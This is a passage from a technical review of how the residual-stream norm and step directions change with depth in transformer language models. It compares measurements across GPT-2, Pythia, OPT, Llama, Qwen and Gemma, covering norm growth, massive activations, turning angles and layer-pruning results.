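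The streams may be less independent than the design allows. Alimaskina and colleagues studied nanoGPT models with four streams and found that one stream came to dominate. Blocks mostly read from and wrote to that stream, its norm grew much larger than the others in deeper layers, and the streams mixed little after the early layers. In such a model, the dominant stream could be analyzed in place of the ordinary residual stream. But the imbalance shrank substantially when they gave each stream slightly different learned scales at the start, which weakens the case for choosing any one stream.

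## Growth of the residual norm in released models

The claim that the residual norm grows exponentially with depth comes from a 2023 survey of open-weight models. Two researchers ran the survey after independently noticing the growth, one in GPT-2 small and the other in GPT-2 XL. Later measurements support the claim that the norm grows much more strongly than the claim that the growth is exponential, and they disagree on the rate.

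### The 2023 survey

For GPT-2 XL, the researchers had GPT-4 write dozens of strings that resembled the model's training text, and added a few of their own. They recorded the norm at every layer for every token position except the first. They then plotted norm curves for other GPT-2 models, OPT, and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia.

Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The curve for GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, is nearly straight from layer 5 to layer 41. Over those 36 layers, the norm grows by an average factor of about 1.045 per layer, or 4.9-fold in total. The per-layer factor starts high, drops within the first few layers, and then stays nearly constant just above 1, which is the evidence for exponential growth.

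The other models fit exponential growth less closely. The OPT curves rise steadily, with long straight stretches. In the two smallest GPT-2 models, GPT-2 small and a compressed version called DistilGPT2, the norm grows faster than exponentially, so the growth factor increases with depth. The standard deviation of GPT-2 small's coordinates rises from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the twelfth, an average growth factor of about 1.21 per layer.

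In some of the EleutherAI models, the norm falls in the later layers, although the researchers had expected it always to grow. To shorten the stream, a sublayer must write a vector that cancels part of it, but the sublayer reads only a normalized copy, which doesn't show how long that vector should be. The researchers suggested that these models might have learned to predict the missing scale. They also noted that Pythia's model card describes its architecture as the same as OPT's. However, Pythia, unlike OPT, computes attention and MLP in parallel and adds no position vector, so architecture may explain the contrast between the families.

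The researchers used TransformerLens, a library that rewrites a model's weights without changing its predictions. It removes the mean from every residual vector, which probably changes the curves little, because Gupta and colleagues found almost no mean component in the models they tested. It also merges each LayerNorm's learned gains into the weights that follow it, which affects what the researchers could conclude about causes.

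### Looking for the cause in the weights

Each sublayer in GPT-2 XL receives an input of fixed norm, yet the norm of sublayer outputs grows across layers at roughly the same rate as that of the residual stream. The norm of the MLP output rises from about 10 to about 100 over the network. The norm of the attention output is smaller and follows the same trend until about layer 30, where it starts to fall below it.

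Outputs could grow with depth because later layers have larger weights and turn inputs of the same size into longer outputs. They could also grow because the inputs differ in some way that normalization does not remove. For example, two vectors of equal length might contain different numbers of features, and the one with more features might activate more neurons and produce a longer output. If later inputs contained more features, outputs could grow even if every layer had weights of the same size.

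For each attention head, the researchers multiplied the value and output matrices, which together determine what the head writes, and measured the product's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This norm is the typical length of the head's output for random inputs whose coordinates are independent and have variance 1. In GPT-2 XL, which has 25 heads per layer, these norms grow at about the same rate as the actual attention output. The bias added to the output is negligible until the final layers. The similar growth rates support the first explanation, although some of the growth may come from the LayerNorm gains that TransformerLens had merged into the matrices.

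Although the growth rates match, the sizes differ. When the researchers fed random vectors through all 25 heads and added the results, the sum was five times as long as the real attention output. This is because each head's matrix norm is close to the norm of the real output, and a sum of 25 unrelated vectors of equal length is √25 = 5 times as long as one of them. On real inputs, the heads therefore produce smaller outputs than their weights allow. This may be because they average over several tokens or, as the researchers suggested, because they attend heavily to the first token, whose contribution may be small.

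The researchers fed the MLP in every layer random vectors with the same mean and variance. The output norm still grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 30 and 43, so growth in that range is built into the MLPs and does not depend on a hidden property of the residual stream. But the random inputs produced outputs with much larger norms than real inputs did, and they activated about four times as many neurons.

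No single part of the MLP explains the growth. The norms of the input matrix, the product of the two matrices and the biases all grow too slowly or not at all. The fraction of neurons with positive input does grow at about the right rate, for both real and random vectors, but only from layer 5 to about layer 20. The two findings cover separate stretches of the network, leaving layers from about 20 to 30 unexplained. The evidence favors larger effective weights in later layers as the main cause but does not identify the mechanism.

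The direction of the outputs also contributes to the growth. The researchers calculated how fast the stream would grow if each output were uncorrelated with it, and the observed growth was much faster. Outputs in GPT-2 XL must therefore point partly along the stream, so the square-root baseline's assumption of orthogonal steps does not hold for the trained model.

### Overshadowing instead of erasing

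The researchers favored the explanation that training produces this growth because old content is easier to overshadow than to erase. To erase a vector v from the stream, a layer has to write −v at the right length, but normalization removes information about that length from the layer's input. Writing new content with a slightly larger norm than before is simpler. At 4.5% growth per layer, something written 30 layers earlier has about a quarter of its original share of the norm. Information that later layers still need would have to be amplified in between, and the researchers thought that a few circuits might do this.

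The researchers presented this as a guess. Weight decay works against such growth, although they later added that many training programs exempt LayerNorm gains from it. Weight decay does not explain the falling norms either. They report that OPT and GPT-Neo were trained with a decay of 0.1 and Pythia with 0.01, so the norm grows steadily in a family with strong decay and has a less regular profile in one with weak decay.

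Readers of the survey raised several objections and alternatives:

- One asked why LayerNorm does not already solve the problem. It fixes the size of what a layer reads, but not the size of what the layer writes relative to the stream.
- Another suggested vanishing gradients, in which the training signal shrinks as it passes back through the layers. One of the researchers replied that this is a problem of post-norm models and would be unlikely to produce such a regular curve.
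- A third proposed that a longer stream has room for more nearly orthogonal features, and predicted faster growth in models with more attention heads. This is hard to reconcile with normalization, since lengthening a vector doesn't change its angles to other vectors.

A follow-up experiment on GPT-2 XL tested how much later layers depend on older outputs by letting each sublayer read only the most recent ones, up to a chosen horizon. The loss was nearly 9 with the shortest horizon and fell toward the normal value of 3.14 as the horizon widened, most steeply between horizons of 10 and 25. Older outputs therefore matter less than recent ones, but their influence fades slowly. This is consistent with 4.5% growth per layer, which leaves an output with 64% of its original share after 10 layers and 33% after 25. The test is imprecise because a wide horizon removes nothing from the early layers,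 so part of the recovery occurs because the restriction affects fewer layers.

Evidence from other models weakens the claim that it is hard for layers to erase what is already in the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that, through much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, updates point mostly against the stream and so cancel part of it. The falling norms in some EleutherAI models also require cancellation. Trained models evidently both cancel existing content and overshadow it with larger updates, though overshadowing may be easier in GPT-2 XL.

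### First tokens and padding

The survey excluded the first position because its norm follows a different curve. In GPT-2 XL, this position held an end-of-text marker. The norm there jumps in the early layers, stays high, and drops near the end, with a growth factor below 1 after layer 35. Padding tokens, which fill short prompts up to a common length, follow the same pattern.

The researchers again explain this by scale. A token in the first position cannot attend to any other, so a given marker there produces the same vectors in every text. The model can therefore learn their exact length and cancel them later. The researchers explain padding the same way. On this account, the exception supports the idea that cancellation is difficult elsewhere because the scale is unknown. The account does not explain why such a large norm appears at all.

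More specifically, these positions have massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) gives the usual definition of a massive activation as a single coordinate whose magnitude is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. Such coordinates occur in fixed dimensions, mostly at the first token or at delimiters such as punctuation. They accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention despite carrying little content. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head still has to attend to some tokens even when none are useful to it.

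One such coordinate can account for nearly all of the norm. A vector of 4,096 coordinates with a bell-shaped distribution and a median magnitude of 1 has a norm of about 95, and a single extra coordinate of 1,000 raises it to about 1,004. If early layers write this coordinate and late layers remove it, the norm rises, stays level and falls, as it does at the first position in GPT-2 XL. Removing it takes a very long step, because a layer must write at least 900 in the opposite direction to shrink the vector's norm from 1,000 to 100.

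The largest coordinate in the stream has a similar profile. In a model with 19 million parameters, it peaks at about 350 midway through the six blocks. In a model with 125 million, it stays near 600 from block 5 to block 8 of 12 and then declines. According to the survey, these curves may come from the first token position.

A single coordinate does not always dominate the sink token. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, setting the largest coordinate to zero changed the token's overall scale by only about 5%, because several other coordinates were nearly as large. By contrast, the fully trained Pythia models they examined have a few very large coordinates well separated from the rest. The sink is also not always the first token, so leaving out position 0, as the survey did, may not remove every exceptional token. Excluding tokens by their norm, as Song and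 colleagues do, is safer.

### Later measurements

Two papers report growth for other families, although neither was designed to study it. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) treats a model's layers as successive moments of a dynamical system, and measures norms in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B-Base on Wikipedia text. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) studies arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J 6B, an older EleutherAI model. It records the residual stream only at the equals sign that ends problems such as "23+17=", and only at five layers per model.

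In the table, a tilde marks values calculated from the reported figures on the assumption of a constant rate between the two end layers.

| Model | Layers in model | Range measured | Total growth | Growth factor per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 5 to 41 | ~4.9 | 1.045 | 2023 survey |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | First to last | 8 | ~1.21 | 2023 survey |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | "Analysed range" | 4.3 | 1.111 | Dhor and Chen |
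| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | "Analysed range" | 1.5 | 1.077 | Dhor and Chen |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | "Analysed range" | 4.4 | 1.326 | Dhor and Chen |
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 4 to 24 | 3.1 | ~1.058 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 4 to 28 | 3.7 | ~1.056 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4 to 28 | 8.8 | ~1.095 | Kumar and colleagues |

The rates in different rows are not directly comparable, because growth is often faster at the ends of a network than in the middle, and the ranges include different parts of it. Dhor and Chen's figures are especially hard to compare because they do not list the layers of the "analysed range" beside them. Their growth factors and totals also either cover different layers or describe very uneven growth. At a constant factor of 1.111 per layer, the norm in GPT-2 small would grow by a total factor of only 3.5 over all 12 layers, not the reported 4.3.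 In Qwen3-8B-Base, a constant factor of 1.326 per layer would reach the reported total of 4.4 after little more than five of the 36 layers.

A third paper, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reports the largest growth and is the least reliable. It describes exponential growth as consistent across models and gives the example of Llama-3.2-1B, with a mean norm of 9.26 at layer 0 and 941.86 at layer 31. That model has only 16 blocks, so it has no layer 31. The layer number would fit a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, which the paper also studies, but then the hundredfold increase would have to be reconciled with the 8.8-fold rise that Kumar and colleagues found over most of that model's depth.

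Their derivation is also inconsistent, because it assumes that each update is approximately aligned with the stream but uses the formula for updates at right angles to it. For an update 0.3 times as long as the stream, that formula gives a growth factor of 1.04, while an aligned update gives 1.30. They also don't show that the relative step stays constant. According to its caption, the plot they cite for the norm shows how far the vectors for harmful prompts lie from their average. For these reasons, the table leaves out their figures.

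### The norm almost always rises

Averages can hide tokens whose norm falls, so the best test of direction follows individual tokens. Wu and Varshney (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Perspective on Transformers for Causal Language Modeling*, did this for GPT-2 and the original LLaMA models on two text collections, WikiText-103 and 1 Billion Words. They counted the tokens whose norm never decreases from one layer to the next:

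| Model | WikiText-103 | 1 Billion Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92.4% | 83.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 86.0% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The norm did not decrease in 98.2% to 99.3% of individual transitions between layers. The paper compares its results with a chance model in which every transition is equally likely to go up or down, so an unbroken rise over 11 layers would occur about once in 2,000 cases. This test is too easy to pass, since the norm grows even with random weights. The percentages are more useful as a description of how rarely the norm falls in these three models. The paper lists GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters, but the 11 layers in its calculation fit the 12-layer model with 124 million.

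Decreases in the norm are concentrated in a minority of tokens. In LLaMA-7B on WikiText-103, 1.8% of transitions are decreases, or about 0.6 per token, but 86% of tokens have none, so the other 14% must average about four each. These tokens could include delimiters with massive activations, but not first tokens, because the study used only the fifth and later positions.

Wu and Varshney also left out the last layer, where they found that the pattern may not hold. This exception could be a measurement artifact if their last recorded vector had already passed through the final normalization layer.

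Growth in the residual norm thus replicates well. Every row of the table shows an increase, across GPT-2, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and the EleutherAI models, and the survey adds OPT. The later declines in some EleutherAI models limit the claim, but they do not occur across the whole family. In Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, the norm grows more than threefold over the ranges that Kumar and colleagues sampled. In all these families the norm rises from early to late layers, though not always at every layer.

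### An exponential is a good fit in some models

Comparing the norm at two layers cannot establish that growth is exponential, but it can rule out slower alternatives. If every layer added a step of equal length, orthogonal to the others, the norm could rise at most 2.6-fold between layers 4 and 28, and at most 2.4-fold between layers 4 and 24. A norm proportional to depth would rise sevenfold and sixfold over the same ranges. The increases in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J lie between these two predictions, so growth much slower than exponential could produce them. The increase in Llama 3.1 8B exceeds both, so rapid growth is more certain there, but it may not be exponential.

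Dhor and Chen offer a different kind of evidence. At each layer they analyzed, they fitted a linear map that predicts selected features of the next layer's vector from the same features of the current one. An eigenvalue of this map above 1 indicates a combination of features that grows. After they added the logarithm of the norm to the features, the largest eigenvalue came close to the measured growth factor:

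| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Measured growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.137 | 1.111 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.107 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.291 | 1.326 |

The values agree to within 3%, but the growth rates they imply agree less closely. In Gemma-2-2B, for instance, these are 10.7% and 7.7% per layer. The match also does not follow from exponential growth, because if the norm grows by a constant factor, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount at each layer, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1. Each layer was fitted separately, so the result provides little evidence about whether the rate stays constant over depth.

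In Llama 3.1 70B, the residual norm is unlikely to grow at a constant rate over the full depth, because the steps shift from pointing against the stream to pointing along it. If every step had a relative length of 0.3, the norm would grow by a factor of 1.015 per step at a cosine of −0.1 and 1.072 at a cosine of 0.1. The growth rate could stay constant only if the relative steps in the first half were long enough to make up for their direction.

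The residual norm grows exponentially through long stretches of GPT-2 XL and several other models in the survey, and Kim and colleagues saw this pattern develop during training in their pre-norm models. The exponential form does not hold in GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, where growth accelerates, or in the EleutherAI models whose norms decline. It should also not hold in models that normalize sublayer outputs. Gemma-2-2B does this, and its small total growth is consistent with that expectation.

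### There is no common rate

The similar growth factors for GPT-2 XL (1.045), Pythia 6.9B (1.056) and GPT-J (1.058) are weak evidence of a shared rate of about 5% per layer. Pythia and GPT-J come from the same developer, compute attention and MLP in parallel, and were trained on the Pile. The GPT-2 XL figure comes from different prompts and token positions, and from a range of layers chosen because the curve was straight there.

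The fairest comparison in the table is between Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both have 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and Kumar and colleagues measured both at the same layers and on the same final token. Llama's norm grew 8.8-fold and Pythia's grew 3.7-fold. Depth and width can't explain this difference, and measuring depth in different units would not remove it. The families also differ in training data, normalization and block layout, any of which could be responsible.

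Even for a single model, the growth rate depends on how it is measured. The two figures for GPT-2 small, 1.21 and 1.111, differ from each other by more than the figures for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B do. The factor of 1.045 is therefore best read as describing GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, not as a constant of transformer language models.

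## Step sizes in the first, middle and last layers

Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual-stream vector in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT. Norm curves show only the vector's length. In Pythia and Qwen2.5, the first and last layers turn the vector sharply, and the layers between them turn it by small, similar amounts. OPT's last layer does not turn it sharply. In Llama 3.1, the small steps are mostly in the second half of the network.

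### Turning angles in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OPT

Pythia-410m has 24 layers. The first and last each turn the average token's vector by close to 90°, and the 22 layers in between turn it by about 26° each. If every middle layer turned the vector in a new random direction, the cosine of their total turn would be the product of the cosines of the individual turns. The cosine of 26° is 0.90, and 0.90 to the 22nd power is about 0.10, which corresponds to 84°. The middle layers together would then turn the vector almost as far as the first layer does.

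Short embeddings would explain the large first turn, as in the square-root baseline, but the later turns do not follow that baseline. The baseline turn falls below 26° after the fifth layer and reaches 12° at the last, whereas the turns in Pythia-410m stay level and then jump. Most of Pythia-410m's middle layers therefore turn the stream more than orthogonal steps of equal length would.

The 0.4% of tokens that stop turning early might indicate that simple inputs need fewer layers. Liu and colleagues found these tokens by treating each token's 24 turning angles as a point in 24-dimensional space and plotting the points along the two directions in which they varied most. The points formed a large cluster near an idealized profile of 26° in every middle layer, and a small cluster near a profile in which the token turns for six middle layers, stays still for the next sixteen, and turns by 90°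 at the end.

The small cluster holds 0.4% of the sample's two million tokens, or 8,000. The researchers found the first tokens of documents in it, but the sample contained only 4,800 documents, so the cluster must also hold other tokens. These may be delimiters with massive activations, which would also explain why the tokens in this cluster seem to stop turning. If a vector is 30 times as long as usual, a step that would turn a typical token by 26° turns it by only about 1°. The turn at the end would then come from late layers removing the massive activation. If so, the layers may write as much to these tokens as to any others, and their small angles are poor evidence that simple inputs finish early.

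The profile also appears in the other Pythia sizes and in Qwen2.5. OPT differs in its last layer, and its two clusters also lie much closer together. The smaller cluster holds 1.3% of tokens in OPT-13b. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last several layers of OPT together perform a fixed operation that other families perform only in the last layer.

Consecutive steps in the middle layers are close to orthogonal, which is hard to reconcile with a smooth path. The researchers trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. When the larger network's layers had independent random weights, the small networks learned to take nearly orthogonal consecutive steps, with turns of similar size throughout, much like the middle layers of a language model. The researchers infer that the middle layers act as an ensemble, in which each layer makes a similar but noisy contribution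 and the errors partly cancel. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The angle between steps is weak evidence by itself, because steps in an untrained network are also nearly orthogonal.

### How much of the last turn comes from the final norm

The 90° turn at the end may include a turn by the final norm, whose share has a simple estimate. In RMSNorm, only the learned gains g change the vector's direction. If the sizes of the coordinates are unrelated to the gains, then

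```
cos(turn caused by the norm) = mean(g) / √(mean(g²))
```

Gains with a standard deviation of 30% of their mean turn the vector by 17°, and gains with a standard deviation equal to their mean turn it by 45°. Positive gains turn any vector by less than 90°. The last block's turn is at least the measured turn minus the norm's turn, so if the measured turn is 90° and the norm accounts for 17°, the block turned the vector by at least 73°.

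The estimate is too low when the gains shrink a few very large coordinates, and the norm could then account for most of the turn. In Pythia, which uses LayerNorm, the mean subtraction and the learned bias can also add to the turn.

Layer swaps provide evidence about the last block without relying on the saved states. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped adjacent layers and compared the models' output probabilities before and after. Swapping the last two layers severely disrupted Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's mostly unchanged. Pythia's last layer therefore does something that the layer before it cannot do in its place.

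Pythia, unlike GPT-2 and OPT, has separate input and output embeddings, so its last layer may have to turn the vector toward a separate set of output directions. That would fit both the swaps and the turning angles. Comparing Qwen2.5 models of different sizes could test this conjecture, because only the larger ones have separate embeddings.

Raw vectors from Llama 3.1 70B, taken before the final norm, show no comparable turn. Csordás and colleagues report very high cosines between all neighboring layers, often close to 1. The middle layers of Pythia-410m broadly agree with this, since a turn of 26° has a cosine of 0.90, but the 90° turns at the first and last layers have a cosine of 0. The final norm might explain the disagreement at the last layer, but not at the first. Either the model families differ there, or the texts and averaging methods matter more than the agreement in the middle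 layers would imply.

Late steps would still be long even if the norm explained most of the 90° turn. Lad and colleagues measured MLP outputs in 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, and in every model their norm peaks in the final layers. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) summed each layer's attention and MLP outputs to get its step in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models. The step's length grows with depth throughout and rises most sharply near the end, by up to a factor of ten. The step also grows relative to the stream, unless the stream lengthens as fast over the same layers.

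### Relative steps in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3

In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative step stays fairly level through the first half of the network, drops sharply near the middle, and remains low until it rises again in the last few layers. This rise does not depend on the final norm. The drop is largest in the attention sublayers. The steps get longer with depth, but more slowly than the stream does.

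Llama 3.1 8B and 405B have the same drop near the middle and the same rise at the end. The Qwen 3 models vary more. In the 8B and especially the 14B, the relative contribution of later layers is steadier than in Llama. In the 32B, early layers contribute less than late ones. The mid-depth drop therefore replicates between two Llama 3.1 models that differ about fiftyfold in size, but not across the three Qwen 3 models.

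Csordás and colleagues chose mathematics problems because earlier studies had found that changes to a model's layers affect mathematics most. Their ten prompts are enough to show a sharp drop that recurs in three models, but are a weaker basis for comparing Llama with Pythia, which Liu and colleagues measured on general web text.

### A slow middle or a slow second half

A third set of measurements supports the finding that the residual stream changes slowly in the second half of the layers. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) measured the angle between the input to one layer and the input to another n layers later, for many values of n. They measured it at the last token of each of 10,000 web texts, in seven models from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. For most models, the angle was smallest across blocks of deeper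 layers and largest or nearly largest across blocks that included the last layer.

| Models | Measure | Where steps are small | At the end | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Qwen2.5 | Turning angle | All middle layers | Large turn in the last layer | Liu and colleagues |
| OPT | Turning angle | Most middle layers | No large average turn in the last layer | Liu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | Relative step | Second half | Rise over the last few layers | Csordás and colleagues |
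| Qwen 3 8B, 14B | Relative step | Second half, but less clearly | – | Csordás and colleagues |
| Qwen 3 32B | Relative step | Early layers | – | Csordás and colleagues |
| Llama-2, Mistral, first-generation Qwen, Phi-2 | Angle across n layers | Deeper layers, with exceptions | Large angle across blocks that include the last layer | Gromov and colleagues |

A "slow middle" is slow compared with the two ends, while a "slow second half" is slow compared with the first half. Both can be true of one model if its steps are very long at the first layer, moderate through the rest of the first half, and short in the second half until the end. The two claims conflict only where Liu and colleagues describe the turns in the middle layers as even.

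The choice of measure does not explain this conflict, because a sharp drop in relative step near mid-depth would also appear in the turning angles. For a relative step of 0.3, changing its cosine with the stream from −0.1 to 0.1 reduces the turning angle only from 17° to 16°. Halving the relative step as well reduces the angle to about 8°. The even turning angles in Pythia-410m are therefore evidence that it has no such drop.

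The difference more likely comes from the models. Two generations of Llama move slowly through the second half of their layers, while Pythia and Qwen2.5 take even steps through the middle layers. Qwen 3 8B and 14B have steadier profiles that fall between these patterns. Differences in text and token selection may also contribute. The most useful missing measurements would be Llama 3.1 on web text and Pythia on mathematics problems.

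Song and colleagues found a related pattern at the level of whole documents. They measured how easily a token's document can be identified from its vector, and how many directions the vectors within a document occupy. In their eight trained models, identification gets easier quickly in the early layers and slowly afterwards, while the number of directions changes little. Documents enter the region where they stay at a median of 11% of the depth. This supports a fast start followed by slow change across five families, but the study left out the embedding and the last block, so these results don't cover either end.

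### Whether steps point along the stream or against it

In Llama 3.1 70B, the cosine between the step and the residual stream changes from mostly negative to positive near the middle of the network, where the relative step drops. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative cosine as erasing content, a positive one as strengthening it, and one near zero as writing something new. They found consistent results in the other Llama and Qwen 3 models they tested, so the change of sign replicates better than the drop in relative step.

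They acknowledge two weaknesses in their interpretation. Models probably store many features in overlapping directions, so a step that points slightly against the stream does not necessarily erase any one feature. A layer can also erase one feature and write another in the same step, in which case the cosine would reflect only the erasure.

Lombardo and colleagues describe the steps in Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 as nearly orthogonal to the stream at every depth. They averaged the absolute value of the cosine between step and stream, so their measure cannot detect the change of sign that Csordás and colleagues found. For example, a layer where every token has a cosine of −0.1 gets the same score as one where every token has a cosine of 0.1.

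The average absolute cosine still limits the signed average, which can't be further from zero. If the absolute cosine averages 0.1, the signed cosine must average between −0.1 and 0.1, so "nearly orthogonal" and "changes sign" can both describe the same model. Even a cosine of 0.1 adds noticeably to norm growth.

The position of the smallest cosines is also consistent with a change of sign. Lombardo and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the model's output from each layer's vector, then used these maps to divide each network into three phases, which cover about 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth on average. The absolute cosine is lowest in the middle phase in seven of the eight models and highest in the last phase in all eight. A cosine that passes from negative to positive near mid-depth would be small there, but so would one that stays near zero. Only the signed values for these models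 could separate the two explanations.

In Pythia-410m, the turning angles suggest that steps also point partly against the stream. If steps that turn the stream by 26° were orthogonal to it, they would lengthen it by a factor of 1.11 per layer, or about tenfold over the 22 middle layers. But Liu and colleagues report that the middle layers change the norm little. If the norm stayed constant, the cosine between step and stream would have to be about −0.22. This estimate combines two averages over tokens, so its sign is more reliable than its size.

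### Whether small steps mean unimportant layers

Steps are small and neighboring vectors are similar partly because each layer adds its output to the existing vector. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* measures similarity across layers with a score that runs from 1, when all layers hold equivalent vectors, to the number of layers, when they hold unrelated ones. The score compares which of 10,000 text passages lie close together at each pair of layers, ignoring any rotation of the whole set. For L layers with orthogonal steps of equal size, the score is 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2 even though no layer repeats another's update.

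Trained and random weights give similar scores. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, scores about 1.5, and copies with random weights score about 1.1. For OLMo 2 7B, both scores are close to 1.2. High similarity between layers therefore comes mostly from the residual design. A score of 1.5 does not mean that a model uses only one or two of its layers.

Fifteen of the sixteen models in the study score below the orthogonal reference, most of them by 20% to 44%. The paper attributes this gap largely to correlated steps. This is compatible with the nearly orthogonal consecutive steps in Pythia because the score measures a different kind of similarity. It counts two layers' steps as similar if they separate the same passages from one another, even if the layers write in orthogonal directions. The remaining model, Gemma-3-12b, scores about 18% above the reference, but falls below it when every token's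 vector is scaled to the same length.

Only removing a layer can show whether the model needs it. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and measured the effect on text from the Pile. Deleting the first layer made the models extremely uncertain about the next token, but deleting a middle layer did little damage. Across the study's interventions, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Swapping two adjacent middle layers did less damage than deleting one, so the order of those layers matters less than their presence.

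The first layer's importance is consistent with its large turn. Lad and colleagues regard it as an extension of the embedding, especially in Pythia, where parallel blocks give the first MLP only the current token as input. Deleting the first layer gives every later layer an input unlike any it received in training. This limits what deletion can show, because the damage combines the loss of the first layer's own computation with the errors this causes in later layers.

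Gromov and colleagues removed whole blocks of layers, choosing the block across which the vector turned least. They then repaired the models with a small amount of fine-tuning. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly flat up to a limit and then fell sharply to the level of guessing:

| Family | Share of layers removed before scores collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 45–55% |
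| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen | 20% |

After fine-tuning, an even simpler method worked almost as well. It removed layers from the second-to-last backward and always kept the last one. The last layer, which makes a large turn, is thus worth keeping, while removing the layers before it that make small turns has little effect on results in this kind of test.

Error in predicting ordinary text, however, rose steadily as the researchers removed layers, even after fine-tuning. Scores on grade-school mathematics and on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell when they removed any layers at all. Small steps therefore predict which layers a model can lose while still answering factual multiple-choice questions, but they do not show that those layers do nothing.

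The turning angle is also a better guide for choosing layers to remove than a score for the whole model. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* tried ranking layers for removal by the change in its own score, which did poorly compared with a measure based on the cosine between a layer's input and output. The paper therefore treats vector similarity and tolerance for pruning as separate properties.

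### Effects on the current token and on later ones

Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B contribute to the prediction but depend little on one another. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again without one layer, and recorded how much the steps of all later layers changed. They kept the largest change over all positions and prompts so that rarely used computations would count. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers' steps much less than skipping one in the first half, but it changed the output probabilities about as much.

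In a second version of the experiment, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the effects at later positions. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The models do not seem to use these second-half layers to compute intermediate results that later tokens need.

Part of this decline follows from the architecture. Information from an earlier token can reach a later one only through attention, and attention in a given layer uses the vectors entering that layer. The last layer's output at one position therefore cannot affect another position within the same pass, and the output of a layer near the top can do so only through the few layers above it. The effect must fall to zero at the last layer, but the architecture does not require a sharp drop at the middle, where half of the layers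 remain.

The pattern recurs in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, in the instruction-tuned 70B model, and less strongly in Qwen 3. Qwen 3 32B again differs in its early layers, which seem to gather information without using one another's results from earlier tokens. Large amounts of information start to move between positions only around layer 40, and a single layer appears to move much of it. The late layers of Qwen 3 32B still have less influence on future predictions, so this part of the finding holds even in the model with the most unusual step sizes.

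*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) tracks how the predicted next token changes across layers in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. It uses the "tuned lens", a linear map for each layer that converts that layer's vector into next-token scores. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions changed by the last layer.

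The lens itself could favor common tokens, because its training rewards guessing them when a vector carries little information. Gupta and colleagues trained another version in which the most common token had a thousandth of its usual influence, and that token still dominated the early predictions. They also tested the late layers without the lens. They took the vector from a run in which the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer into a run on a question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it beyond a transition point. By then, the early layers had assembled the possible answers, and the vector kept them in later layers.

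The later layers then determine which of the options scores highest, and small steps are enough for that. Suppose that the normalized vector has length 64, as in a model of width 4,096 without gains, and that two tokens have equal scores. If their output vectors differ by a vector of length 1, turning the stream by 1° in the most effective direction changes the difference in scores by 64 × sin 1°, or about 1.1, which roughly triples the odds of one token over the other.

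The layer at which a prediction settles depends on the word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. In Pythia 6.9B, for facts with three-token answers, the first token emerges around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Predicting the first token requires selecting the answer, and the later tokens mostly complete it.

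Csordás and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that Llama or Qwen 3 models use later layers more for harder mathematics problems or for questions with more reasoning steps. The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues recorded when one token's prediction settles, while Csordás and colleagues measured which layers influence the tokens that follow.

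## Whether trajectories contract in the late layers

Several papers describe trajectories as contracting or converging in the late layers, where many predictions settle. They use these words for at least four different changes:

- The norm falls, so the vector becomes shorter.
- Different inputs move closer together, either in distance or in angle.
- The cloud of vectors that many inputs produce loses effective rank, so it spreads along fewer directions.
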